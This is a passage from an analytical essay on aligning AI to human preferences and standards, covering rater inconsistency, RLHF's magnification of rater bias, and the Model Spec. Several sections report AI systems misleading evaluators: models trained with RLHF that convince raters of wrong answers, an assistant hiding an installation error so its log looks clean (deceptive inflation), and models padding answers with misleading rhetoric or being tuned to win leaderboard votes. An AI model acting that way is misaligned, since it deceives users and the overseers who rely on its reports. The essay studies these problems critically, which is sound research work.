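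A fixed ranking makes a model's behaviour easier to predict but can give a bad result in a case its writers did not foresee. Case-by-case judgment is less predictable but can suit an unusual user better. Neither document shows how a model behaves in practice, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Who writes the standards

Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, but companies write them now. OpenAI reports that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that a group from different departments approves the final version. It collects public feedback and has made many changes in response, but the public has no vote. One of the document's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which a tenant and her landlord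 would have little reason to include in a standard they negotiated.

Estlund asks experts what makes them the boss, and the same question applies here. OpenAI partly anticipates it. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality "at a very broad level". Choosing the root rules still involves some of that judgment.

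A defender can reply that someone writes the standard in either case. Developers who train on preference judgments also choose the raters and write their instructions, usually with less publicity. With a published document, critics can at least point to a rule and ask for a different one. Some researchers have asked members of the public to write the principles. Developers could also borrow rules that already have some authority, such as laws. Boeglin (2026) argues for a "law-first approach" to alignment in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. Legislatures and courts have a better claim than a company to settle disputes between citizens, but laws differ between countries and permit a lot of bad advice.

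Tan and colleagues accept that fair standards would require new political institutions as well as technical work. Where no agreement exists, they suggest following the norms that people would agree to if they bargained. That may be sensible for filling small gaps in an existing agreement. When the gaps are larger, whoever works out the imaginary bargain has a lot of freedom to decide the outcome.

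### Who checks that a model has met them

After a developer writes down that an assistant should be helpful, someone still has to judge whether its answers are helpful. Those verdicts come from people, or from a model that learned from people, and they are a proxy for the standard. A rater who mistakes length for thoroughness when asked which answer she prefers may make the same mistake when asked which is more helpful.

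The problem also arises in testing, because someone must decide what the text requires in each case. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible with a small number of examples. It also warns that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Tan and colleagues would like to build formal systems of moral reasoning into AI, but they accept that people would ultimately have to test these systems against human judgments too.

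Still, a written standard can make some errors easier to correct. If the standard requires accurate legal information, anyone can look up the law and show that a rater was wrong to approve a false deadline. Two raters who disagree can argue about what the text means, and the developer can revise it when both readings are reasonable. OpenAI compares this to the way court rulings add detail to a constitution. The advantage shrinks as the terms become vaguer. A rater can't look up whether answer 2 respected the tenant's autonomy or abandoned her when she needed advice.

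### When reasonable people disagree

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the model's answer is correct, or makes that answer politically legitimate.

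A majority of raters might favour a permissive answer on assisted dying, for example, but that would not show they were right, and the minority never agreed to let a group of raters settle the matter. Replacing the raters with a written principle moves the dispute to how the principle is worded. If it is vague enough for everyone to sign, such as a commitment to human dignity, each side will read it differently.

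Tan and colleagues reply that they expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes, and that people would disagree even more sharply over how to weigh preferences when combining them. They add that people who disagree can use different AI systems when those systems have little effect on outsiders. OpenAI reports that its staff often reached real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely, though people who chose to work at the same company probably differ less than the public does.

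These replies work reasonably well for limits that nearly everyone wants, such as a ban on helping to build biological weapons, and for matters that concern only the user. They don't settle disagreements about what the assistant itself should do. The assistant can describe both sides of the debate about assisted dying without endorsing either. But if a patient in a country where it is legal asks for help writing the application, the assistant has to help or refuse, and either response will follow a principle that some reasonable people reject.

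## Whether raters' answers record real preferences

Developers rely on raters' verdicts about particular answers whether they train on people's preferences or on agreed standards. A verdict helps only if it records something the rater thinks, but a rater who has to choose between two answers will pick one even if she has no view about which is better.

### What raters take "helpful" to mean

Raters' verdicts need to be reliable (the same when repeated) and valid (about the right thing). Pooling verdicts from different people also requires measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way for everyone who answers it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable.

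Suppose a developer asks two raters which of two letters to a landlord is more helpful. Letter A is warm, and letter B mentions the legal deadline. One rater takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" and picks A, while the other takes it to mean "informative" and picks B. Both are perfectly reliable, making the same choice every time. But they may agree that A is warmer and B more informative, in which case their different choices are not evidence about their values. If the developer built a warm assistant for one and an informative assistant for the other, it would be responding to two interpretations of "helpful", when clearer instructions might have removed the disagreement.

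Asking raters the same question twice won't reveal whether they understand it differently from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long gap, with the answers in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Yet different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perhaps each rater had a steady but different idea of what counts as the same meaning. The evidence is weak, because even two different raters were within one point of each other 81.5 per cent of the time, and because the raters were judging similarity rather than preference.

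### Answers without opinions behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans had given to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. When asked whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people gave answers that matched about as well over four years as over two. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and many others were answering more or less at random.

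Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change its results dramatically. Critics of Converse's explanation include Christopher Achen, who argued in 1975 that vague questions cause much of the instability in people's answers, because someone with a settled opinion may still not know how to fit it to the wording.

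Even people who do form a preference may form a different one when the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Many students chose the safer bet but demanded more money to give up the riskier one. This pattern is called a preference reversal, and the usual explanation is that people focus on the odds when they choose and on the prize when they name a price.

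Developers use both comparisons and scores, and the two could disagree. A rater might choose letter A over letter B when she sees them side by side, yet give B the higher score when she reads each alone.

Psychologists call a preference that someone forms on the spot a constructed preference. A tenant who decides how to treat her landlord only when she sees two drafts may still have good reasons for her choice. But the developer wants to use that choice to predict what people will want in other conversations, and it will be a poor predictor if the screen layout determined it.

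Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and were asked to explain their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, without telling them. They raised no objection in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. One person, who had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

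This is good evidence against trusting raters' explanations, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. Some may have trusted the page or thought complaining wasn't worth the trouble. Some wrote explanations that matched the answer they had first picked. Wu did not ask the raters to choose again.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people in many countries talk to 21 language models and rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. PluriHarms therefore contains no preferences between answers, and Li and colleagues deliberately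 chose many borderline requests, on which people are most likely to waver.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the observed differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). One PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times, in which the model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help with running a nuclear reactor dangerously and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

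Those cases are hard to defend, but the percentages overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. Up to four models replied to each opening message, so a person who gave different scores to two different replies may have been rating each reply as asked.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one request more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In one such pair, one request was for a description of children tormenting a cat and the other was for a more graphic account of its injuries and decline. A rater who scored the graphic one 20 points higher still counted towards the 240. When the researchers took these differences into account, they classed 78 of the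 673 observations (12 per cent) as strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, the rater's scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of similar pairs. This figure is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20 per cent, but it is close to the 55 per cent they found in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. That pool probably includes many pairs of different answers.

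To explain the contradictions, the researchers examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. They judged that 25 (57 per cent) were non-attitudes, 14 were constructed preferences, 4 came from errors such as not reading the answer, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled opinion. Because they had selected these pairs for inconsistency, the 57 per cent is not an estimate of how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes, and they say their method cannot provide one.

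The labels also depend on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They thought nobody could have a real preference about a polite reply to "Hello", so all 18 contradictory ratings of greetings and similar small talk were labeled non-attitudes. They may well be right, but a rater could also have given a low score by slipping on a slider that showed no number, or by comparing the reply with better ones on the same screen.

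Ghafouri and colleagues think these failures are common in judgments about values, which matter most for alignment. The 44 cases don't establish this, since 26 concerned small talk or facts and only 4 concerned contested values. They don't refute it either, because a model is much more likely to repeat itself word for word after "Hello" than after a question about abortion.

### What happened when they removed inconsistent raters

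The most practical claim in *Position* is that inconsistency changes the result. Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and gave each rater a score for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of their scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores for requests about self-harm are no more alike than a random set of their scores. Most raters' ratios averaged below 1, so their scores were not arbitrary. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance.

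The researchers then simulated a small labelling project, repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped this verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests, but their detailed results show a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure seems to combine these, since they total 28, or 18.7 per cent. Filtering alone would then account for 17 flips, or 11 per cent. Some of those might also have occurred if half the raters had been dropped at random, because so many of the requests were borderline.

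A deeper problem is that the ratio doesn't compare a person's scores for the same request. For example, two raters might score five requests about self-harm that range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One gives scores of 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90 because the subject alarms her. The other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because she reads each request closely. If their scores for other themes are spread equally widely, the second rater has the higher ratio, and the filter would remove her first. The consistent raters' higher harm scores might therefore reflect either better judgment or a blanket reaction to the topic, and the data can't show which.

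Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings. They say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

### Showing people the same two answers again

A cleaner test is to show a rater the same pair of answers twice and see whether she picks the same one. Few researchers have published such tests on AI preference data, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal details about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

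| First verdict | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74 per cent) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59 per cent) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68 per cent) |

These raters were the users themselves, judging answers to their own questions, so they had the knowledge of their own circumstances that Mill valued. The researchers had also picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, but nearly a third of the verdicts had changed three days later. Not all of these changes were reversals, since participants could also switch to "about the same". Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, but the result led the researchers to drop the "slightly better" verdicts when they trained and tested their reward model.

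Ignoring ties, at least two explanations fit 68 per cent agreement when people judge the same pair twice. Preferences may be weak, with each person picking their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a reward model that always predicted each person's usual favourite would then match only 80 per cent of the recorded verdicts. Alternatively, many verdicts may reflect non-attitudes, with 36 per cent completely fixed and the other 64 per cent coin tosses. A single repeat cannot separate these explanations, but ten repeats could, because about 11 per cent of the pairs would get the same verdict every time under the first and about 36 per cent under the second.

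Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same material three times. On one set of conversations, Qwen 3, the most consistent model tested, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61 per cent of cases.

### When errors average out

Many developers would reply that individual raters don't have to be consistent, because their mistakes, if random, cancel out over enough verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. Someone who picks letter A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and they think training on that preference can be defensible.

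Suppose 60 per cent of raters would prefer letter B if they read both letters carefully, but a quarter of all raters click the wrong one by mistake. Letter B's share falls to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55 per cent, which is still a majority. Hiring more raters helps, because by Condorcet's arithmetic a majority of five raters would choose letter B about 59 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 84 per cent.

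Now suppose that only B's supporters make mistakes. A quarter of them click on letter A because it is longer and looks more thorough, while everyone who prefers A clicks correctly. Only 15 people in 100 now make a mistake, instead of 25, but B's share is 45 per cent, so A wins, and hiring more raters only makes this wrong result more certain.

Ghafouri and colleagues' data contain examples of both patterns. They judged that three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contained the same request in different words.

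| Subject of the two requests | Average harm score for each wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5 per cent |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22 per cent |
| Raising a reactor's output while bypassing its safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24 per cent |

About as many raters contradicted themselves over the app as over the reactor. The contradictions over the app nearly cancelled out, so a developer who used the average would have lost little. Those over the reactor mostly went in the same direction and moved the average by 15 points, even with about 90 raters. The raters may have been right to distinguish the reactor requests, because one referred to ignoring alarms and the other to maximising power. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.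 But if the two requests are equally harmful, adding more raters will not correct the difference.

Random errors in raters' answers can also harm training. Wu trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Randomly swapping 10 per cent lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, a drop a developer would hardly notice. But the gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved once about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33 per cent. It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Real raters probably waver most on close pairs, though they would not get every one backwards, as Wu's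 test did.

A more sophisticated reply is that developers can model the errors, either by estimating how careful each rater is or by adding a term for an answer's length and subtracting its effect. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a noise model puts weak and absent preferences on the same scale, when developers should use the weak ones and discard the absent ones. Developers also can't tell from single verdicts whether raters chose long answers by mistake or because they wanted the detail. To find out, they need extra information, such as verdicts on the same content at two lengths.

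### What repeated and reworded questions would settle

People seem to judge most consistently when one answer is clearly better or the request is harmless, and less consistently when the answers are close or the question has several reasonable readings. This pattern is tentative because it rests on ten returning participants and seven pairs of requests. Small talk is an exception. Replies to "Hello" are simple, but rating them on a 100-point scale requires distinctions that raters may not have in mind.

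Developers could measure how much raters waver, and on which kinds of question, by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could also use the repeated items to test whether inattention explains the wavering. If it does, the wavering should mostly disappear among people who pass attention checks, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that it persists.

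Rewording a further 10 to 15 per cent of items and showing each version to different raters would reveal systematic errors, as would swapping the order of the two answers. Researchers could also compare groups of raters, and interview 10 to 20 of them about how they reached their verdicts, to find out whether people understand "helpful" in the same way. A rater could pass all these checks and still be consistently wrong about the tenant's deadline.

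A developer could test whether discarding unstable verdicts produces a better assistant by training one model on all the verdicts and another on only those that stayed the same when repeated, then comparing the two on tasks with a known outcome. The second model would need to beat a third trained on a random sample of the same size, because discarding unstable verdicts also discards many of the hard cases.

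## Whether raters can tell a good answer from a convincing one

A rater who trusts confident writing will reliably choose a confident letter with the wrong legal deadline over a more hesitant one with the right deadline. Training on her choices can then spread the mistake well beyond the letters she read.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose 55 per cent of raters choose a confident letter that gets the law wrong over a careful one that gets it right. In a survey, that would be close to a tie, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the confident letter scores ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher.

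Training does not reproduce this 55–45 split. It pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, held back by the penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the best possible trade-off between the two is:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / λ)

Suppose the model originally wrote one confident, wrong letter for every nine careful ones. With the raters' bias held constant, training would raise the share of wrong letters from 10 per cent to 12 per cent if λ is 1, 45 per cent if λ is 0.1, and 86 per cent if λ is 0.05.

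The same formula magnifies raters' good judgments, which is why RLHF works. But training also produces answers unlike any the raters saw, and some of these may score well only because the reward model has learned the raters' mistakes.

### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how accurate people think it is. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset.

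| Tone requested | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 per cent of answers | 12.5 per cent |
| No instruction | 4.3 per cent | 20.3 per cent |
| Authoritative | 2.2 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges, and they used the most common verdict among several crowdworkers, so an error that only one person noticed could go uncounted. Still, the gap between the error rates reported by crowdworkers and researchers grew from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for authoritative ones.

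Other crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. More assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better answers sounded more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did.

Asking raters about accuracy separately did not fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch did not change whether its claims were true. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have affected how they judged its individual qualities.

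These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates can't be used to judge current assistants. The finding about tone may well hold for longer, because it is about how people read.

### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model worked, and they could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

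The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments or one built from Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model when its programs passed two simple tests, because their raters tended to check programs that way.

| Training | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
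|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9 to 58.5 per cent | 41.0 to 65.1 per cent |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8 to 48.2 per cent | 46.7 to 70.2 per cent |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 to 45.7 per cent | 29.6 to 47.9 per cent |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and slightly more time than before in the programming one, so they were not putting in less effort.

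In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the original study's code. They found that the training code cut passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model did not receive the passage. Under these conditions, the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

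They then repeated the Arena version with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell most of the way back to chance. Even then, they did not see the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, which seems to have depended on details of the set-up.

The correction has limits too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings and retrained only one of the three versions. In the programming task, the original training had cut off about a third of the problems, but nobody has shown how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's group that they had deliberately limited the information, since real raters can't check everything either. If so, the experiment is evidence about training with judges who lack the information they need, and much weaker evidence about ordinary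 RLHF.

Other recent work supports the more modest worry that training can raise approval without making answers better. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its answers the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and literally true but misleading statements.

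*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split, though it didn't measure deception. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, improved results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests that estimate which answers people would prefer. It worsened results on IFEval and FollowBench, which test how well a model follows specific instructions. Training with scores from a checklist written for each request gave better results on most tests, though Skywork scored much higher on AlpacaEval. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have picked the method that was worse at following instructions.

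### When raters see only part of the work

Raters often judge work they can't fully see. An assistant may read web pages or run commands in the background before it reports back, and the user then rates the report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically. The rater in their model forms a belief about whatever she can't see and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief.

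In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software. Suppose the installation fails and the assistant can either leave the error message in the log or hide it. For illustration, let not attempting the installation be worth 0, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, because the user can't fix a fault she doesn't know about.

The rater compares the two logs. When she sees no error message, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant never tried and a 20 per cent chance that it failed and hid the message. The clean log therefore looks to her as if it is worth:

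0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4

This is higher than −1, so she prefers the clean log, even though the result behind it is worth −2. She would prefer the honest log only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50 per cent.

With unlimited comparisons of this kind, RLHF learns to maximise how good the work looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads to behaviour that is not actually the best, the result must show at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour:

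- deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the work more than she would have, and it looks better as a result;
- overjustification: the rater underestimates the work less than she would have, but the system achieves this by doing worse work.

Hiding the error is deceptive inflation. The researchers illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends her entire weekly hour with her supervisor proving how much she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next one. An assistant does the same when it fills its answer with logs the user doesn't want, to prove it did the job.

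The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the rater doesn't know how the trained system tends to behave. If she knew exactly how often it hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear. Developers could instead try to account for her beliefs during training. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF never did. The approach requires developers to know what raters believe about things they can't see. Even then, several different sets of values may explain the same choices.

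### Whether raters should allow for the model's limits

A rater who sees everything still has to decide whether to judge the attempt in front of her or what the system is likely to do after learning from it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that can take a short path along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. If the car drove the short path safely, a rater might reasonably prefer that path. But a car that learns to take it may go over the cliff if it steers slightly less well next time.

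The researchers argue that raters should ideally judge an action by how well the trained system could carry on from there, and they calculate how much a mistaken belief about this could cost. In a simplified setting where the system obeys every preference:

performance ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the rater's largest error about the value of any action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. When γ is 0.9, the loss can be as much as ten times the error, but it may be much smaller.

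In simulations on a grid with cliffs, raters' accurate beliefs about the system only sometimes improved the results. When the system acted at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, against −8.45 for raters who assumed it was perfect. But when it acted at random only 10 per cent of the time, raters who assumed it was perfect produced the better score, 3.11 against 1.47.

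Dandekar and colleagues also showed people a video of a car driving either well or badly, then asked them to choose between clips of fast and cautious driving. Those who had seen the bad driving chose caution more often than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no first video. The analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

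A similar choice arises with the tenant's letter. One draft correctly states the legal deadline, and another tells her to look it up. The first is more useful to her. But if the model often gets deadlines wrong, rewarding that draft could teach it to state them confidently to other tenants. Raters would struggle to allow for this because they rarely know how often the model is wrong. If they guess, their verdicts mix the quality of the letter with their opinion of the model. It seems more sensible for raters to judge only the letter and for developers, who can measure the error rate, to correct for it.

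### What a public vote measures

Judging by appearances also affects how developers and customers compare finished models. Arena's visitors know what they are asking for, but Wen and colleagues note that such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on it. Each vote records which answer a visitor liked after a quick look, and a model's score averages those votes over whatever visitors happened to ask.

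Arena visitors tend to prefer longer answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, considered using Arena data in which the winning answers were on average about 69 per cent longer than the losing ones. Length may not be why they won, since longer answers may have contained more useful detail and better models may write more. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

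In August 2024, Arena's operators introduced a correction for style. They added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a − b + w × d))

The models' scores are a and b, d is the difference in a feature such as length, and w is the weight that best fits the votes. If visitors favour long answers whichever model wrote them, w captures that preference and the scores no longer reflect it. Length mattered far more than headings, bold type or lists. After the correction, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell in the ranking and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

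Correcting a ranking for length and headings can discount extra detail that some visitors want. It also accounts only for features that someone has measured, so the corrected ranking can still reward unwarranted confidence or flattery that users may later regret.

The Llama 4 episode showed how much a model's style could affect its ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that a version called Maverick ranked second on the Arena leaderboard. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download came about 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters, and they tightened their rules.

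Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had together received about 30 per cent.

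One way private testing can help a company is by giving it more chances at a lucky score. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena's operators replied that companies can't just report their best test result, because Arena publishes a score only for the model they release. Fresh votes on that model would remove most of the luck.

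The other advantage is that the company can find out which version voters like and release that one. Arena's operators consider this a legitimate use of testing because it helps developers learn what people prefer. That defence is fair if Arena claims only to measure what visitors like, but it is less convincing when customers treat the ranking as a measure of which model is most accurate or useful.

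Singh and colleagues also showed that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. But an AI model judges that test, so the result doesn't show how much the trained model would have gained with human voters.

### Lay and expert raters

Expert raters should miss fewer errors, but few of these studies isolate the effect of expertise. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in more than ten times as many authoritative-sounding answers as the crowdworkers did. The researchers may have known more, but they also had more reason to check carefully, since the crowdworkers received 60 pence for checking two answers for seven or more types of error.

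Relevant experience offered limited protection in Wen and colleagues' programming task. All ten students knew the programming language, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. In the reading task, the answers treated as correct came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Those people judged the question without seeing a model's argument for one side, so they are only loosely comparable to the study's raters. But the comparison suggests that more time and more than one reader may help as much as better readers.

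Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-motivated raters or carefully combining several raters' judgments. But expertise helps with only part of the judgment. A housing lawyer would notice a false deadline in a tenant's letter but could not tell whether the letter sounded like the tenant.

### Helping raters with AI-written criticism

Another remedy is to give raters an AI system that points out possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find flaws in summaries. Those who could read a model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws.

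OpenAI later trained a model to criticise computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that, for code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The raters may have preferred criticisms that were convincing rather than correct, but the model also caught more of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted. It sometimes invented faults. People working with it invented fewer than it did alone, and wrote more thorough reviews than people working without it.

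Raters can also hear arguments from both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the story. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Like raters who see only part of the work, the judges lacked the full story, but each debater had a reason to point out what the other had left out.

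Raters may defer to the helper. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, tested several kinds of help with fact-checking. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it if they saw only search results and other evidence. For the tenant's letter, a rater shown the relevant law could check the deadline herself, while a rater told that letter B was better might simply adopt the helper's verdict.

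Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a helper is right 90 per cent of the time and raters always follow it. They will also be right 90 per cent of the time, which may be much better than they managed alone, but they will catch none of its mistakes. If the helper has the same blind spots as the model it is checking, training will then reward those mistakes. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though the work on summaries is an exception. A developer would need to measure raters' accuracy separately on the cases the helper gets wrong, and compare it with their accuracy on the same cases without the helper.

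## Whether approval now matches benefit later

A rater who catches every error in an answer can still be wrong about whether it will help. A tenant who rates a letter before her landlord has read it is predicting its effect, and so is someone who rates a comforting conversation the same evening. Developers collect most preference judgments before the outcome is known, because asking right away is easy and later outcomes are hard to trace to one answer. They therefore rely on people's immediate approval to predict how much an answer will help those people.

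### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep liking a "relationship-seeking" assistant, which behaves like a friend. It shows personality and humour, talks as if it had feelings and a past, and takes an interest in the user.

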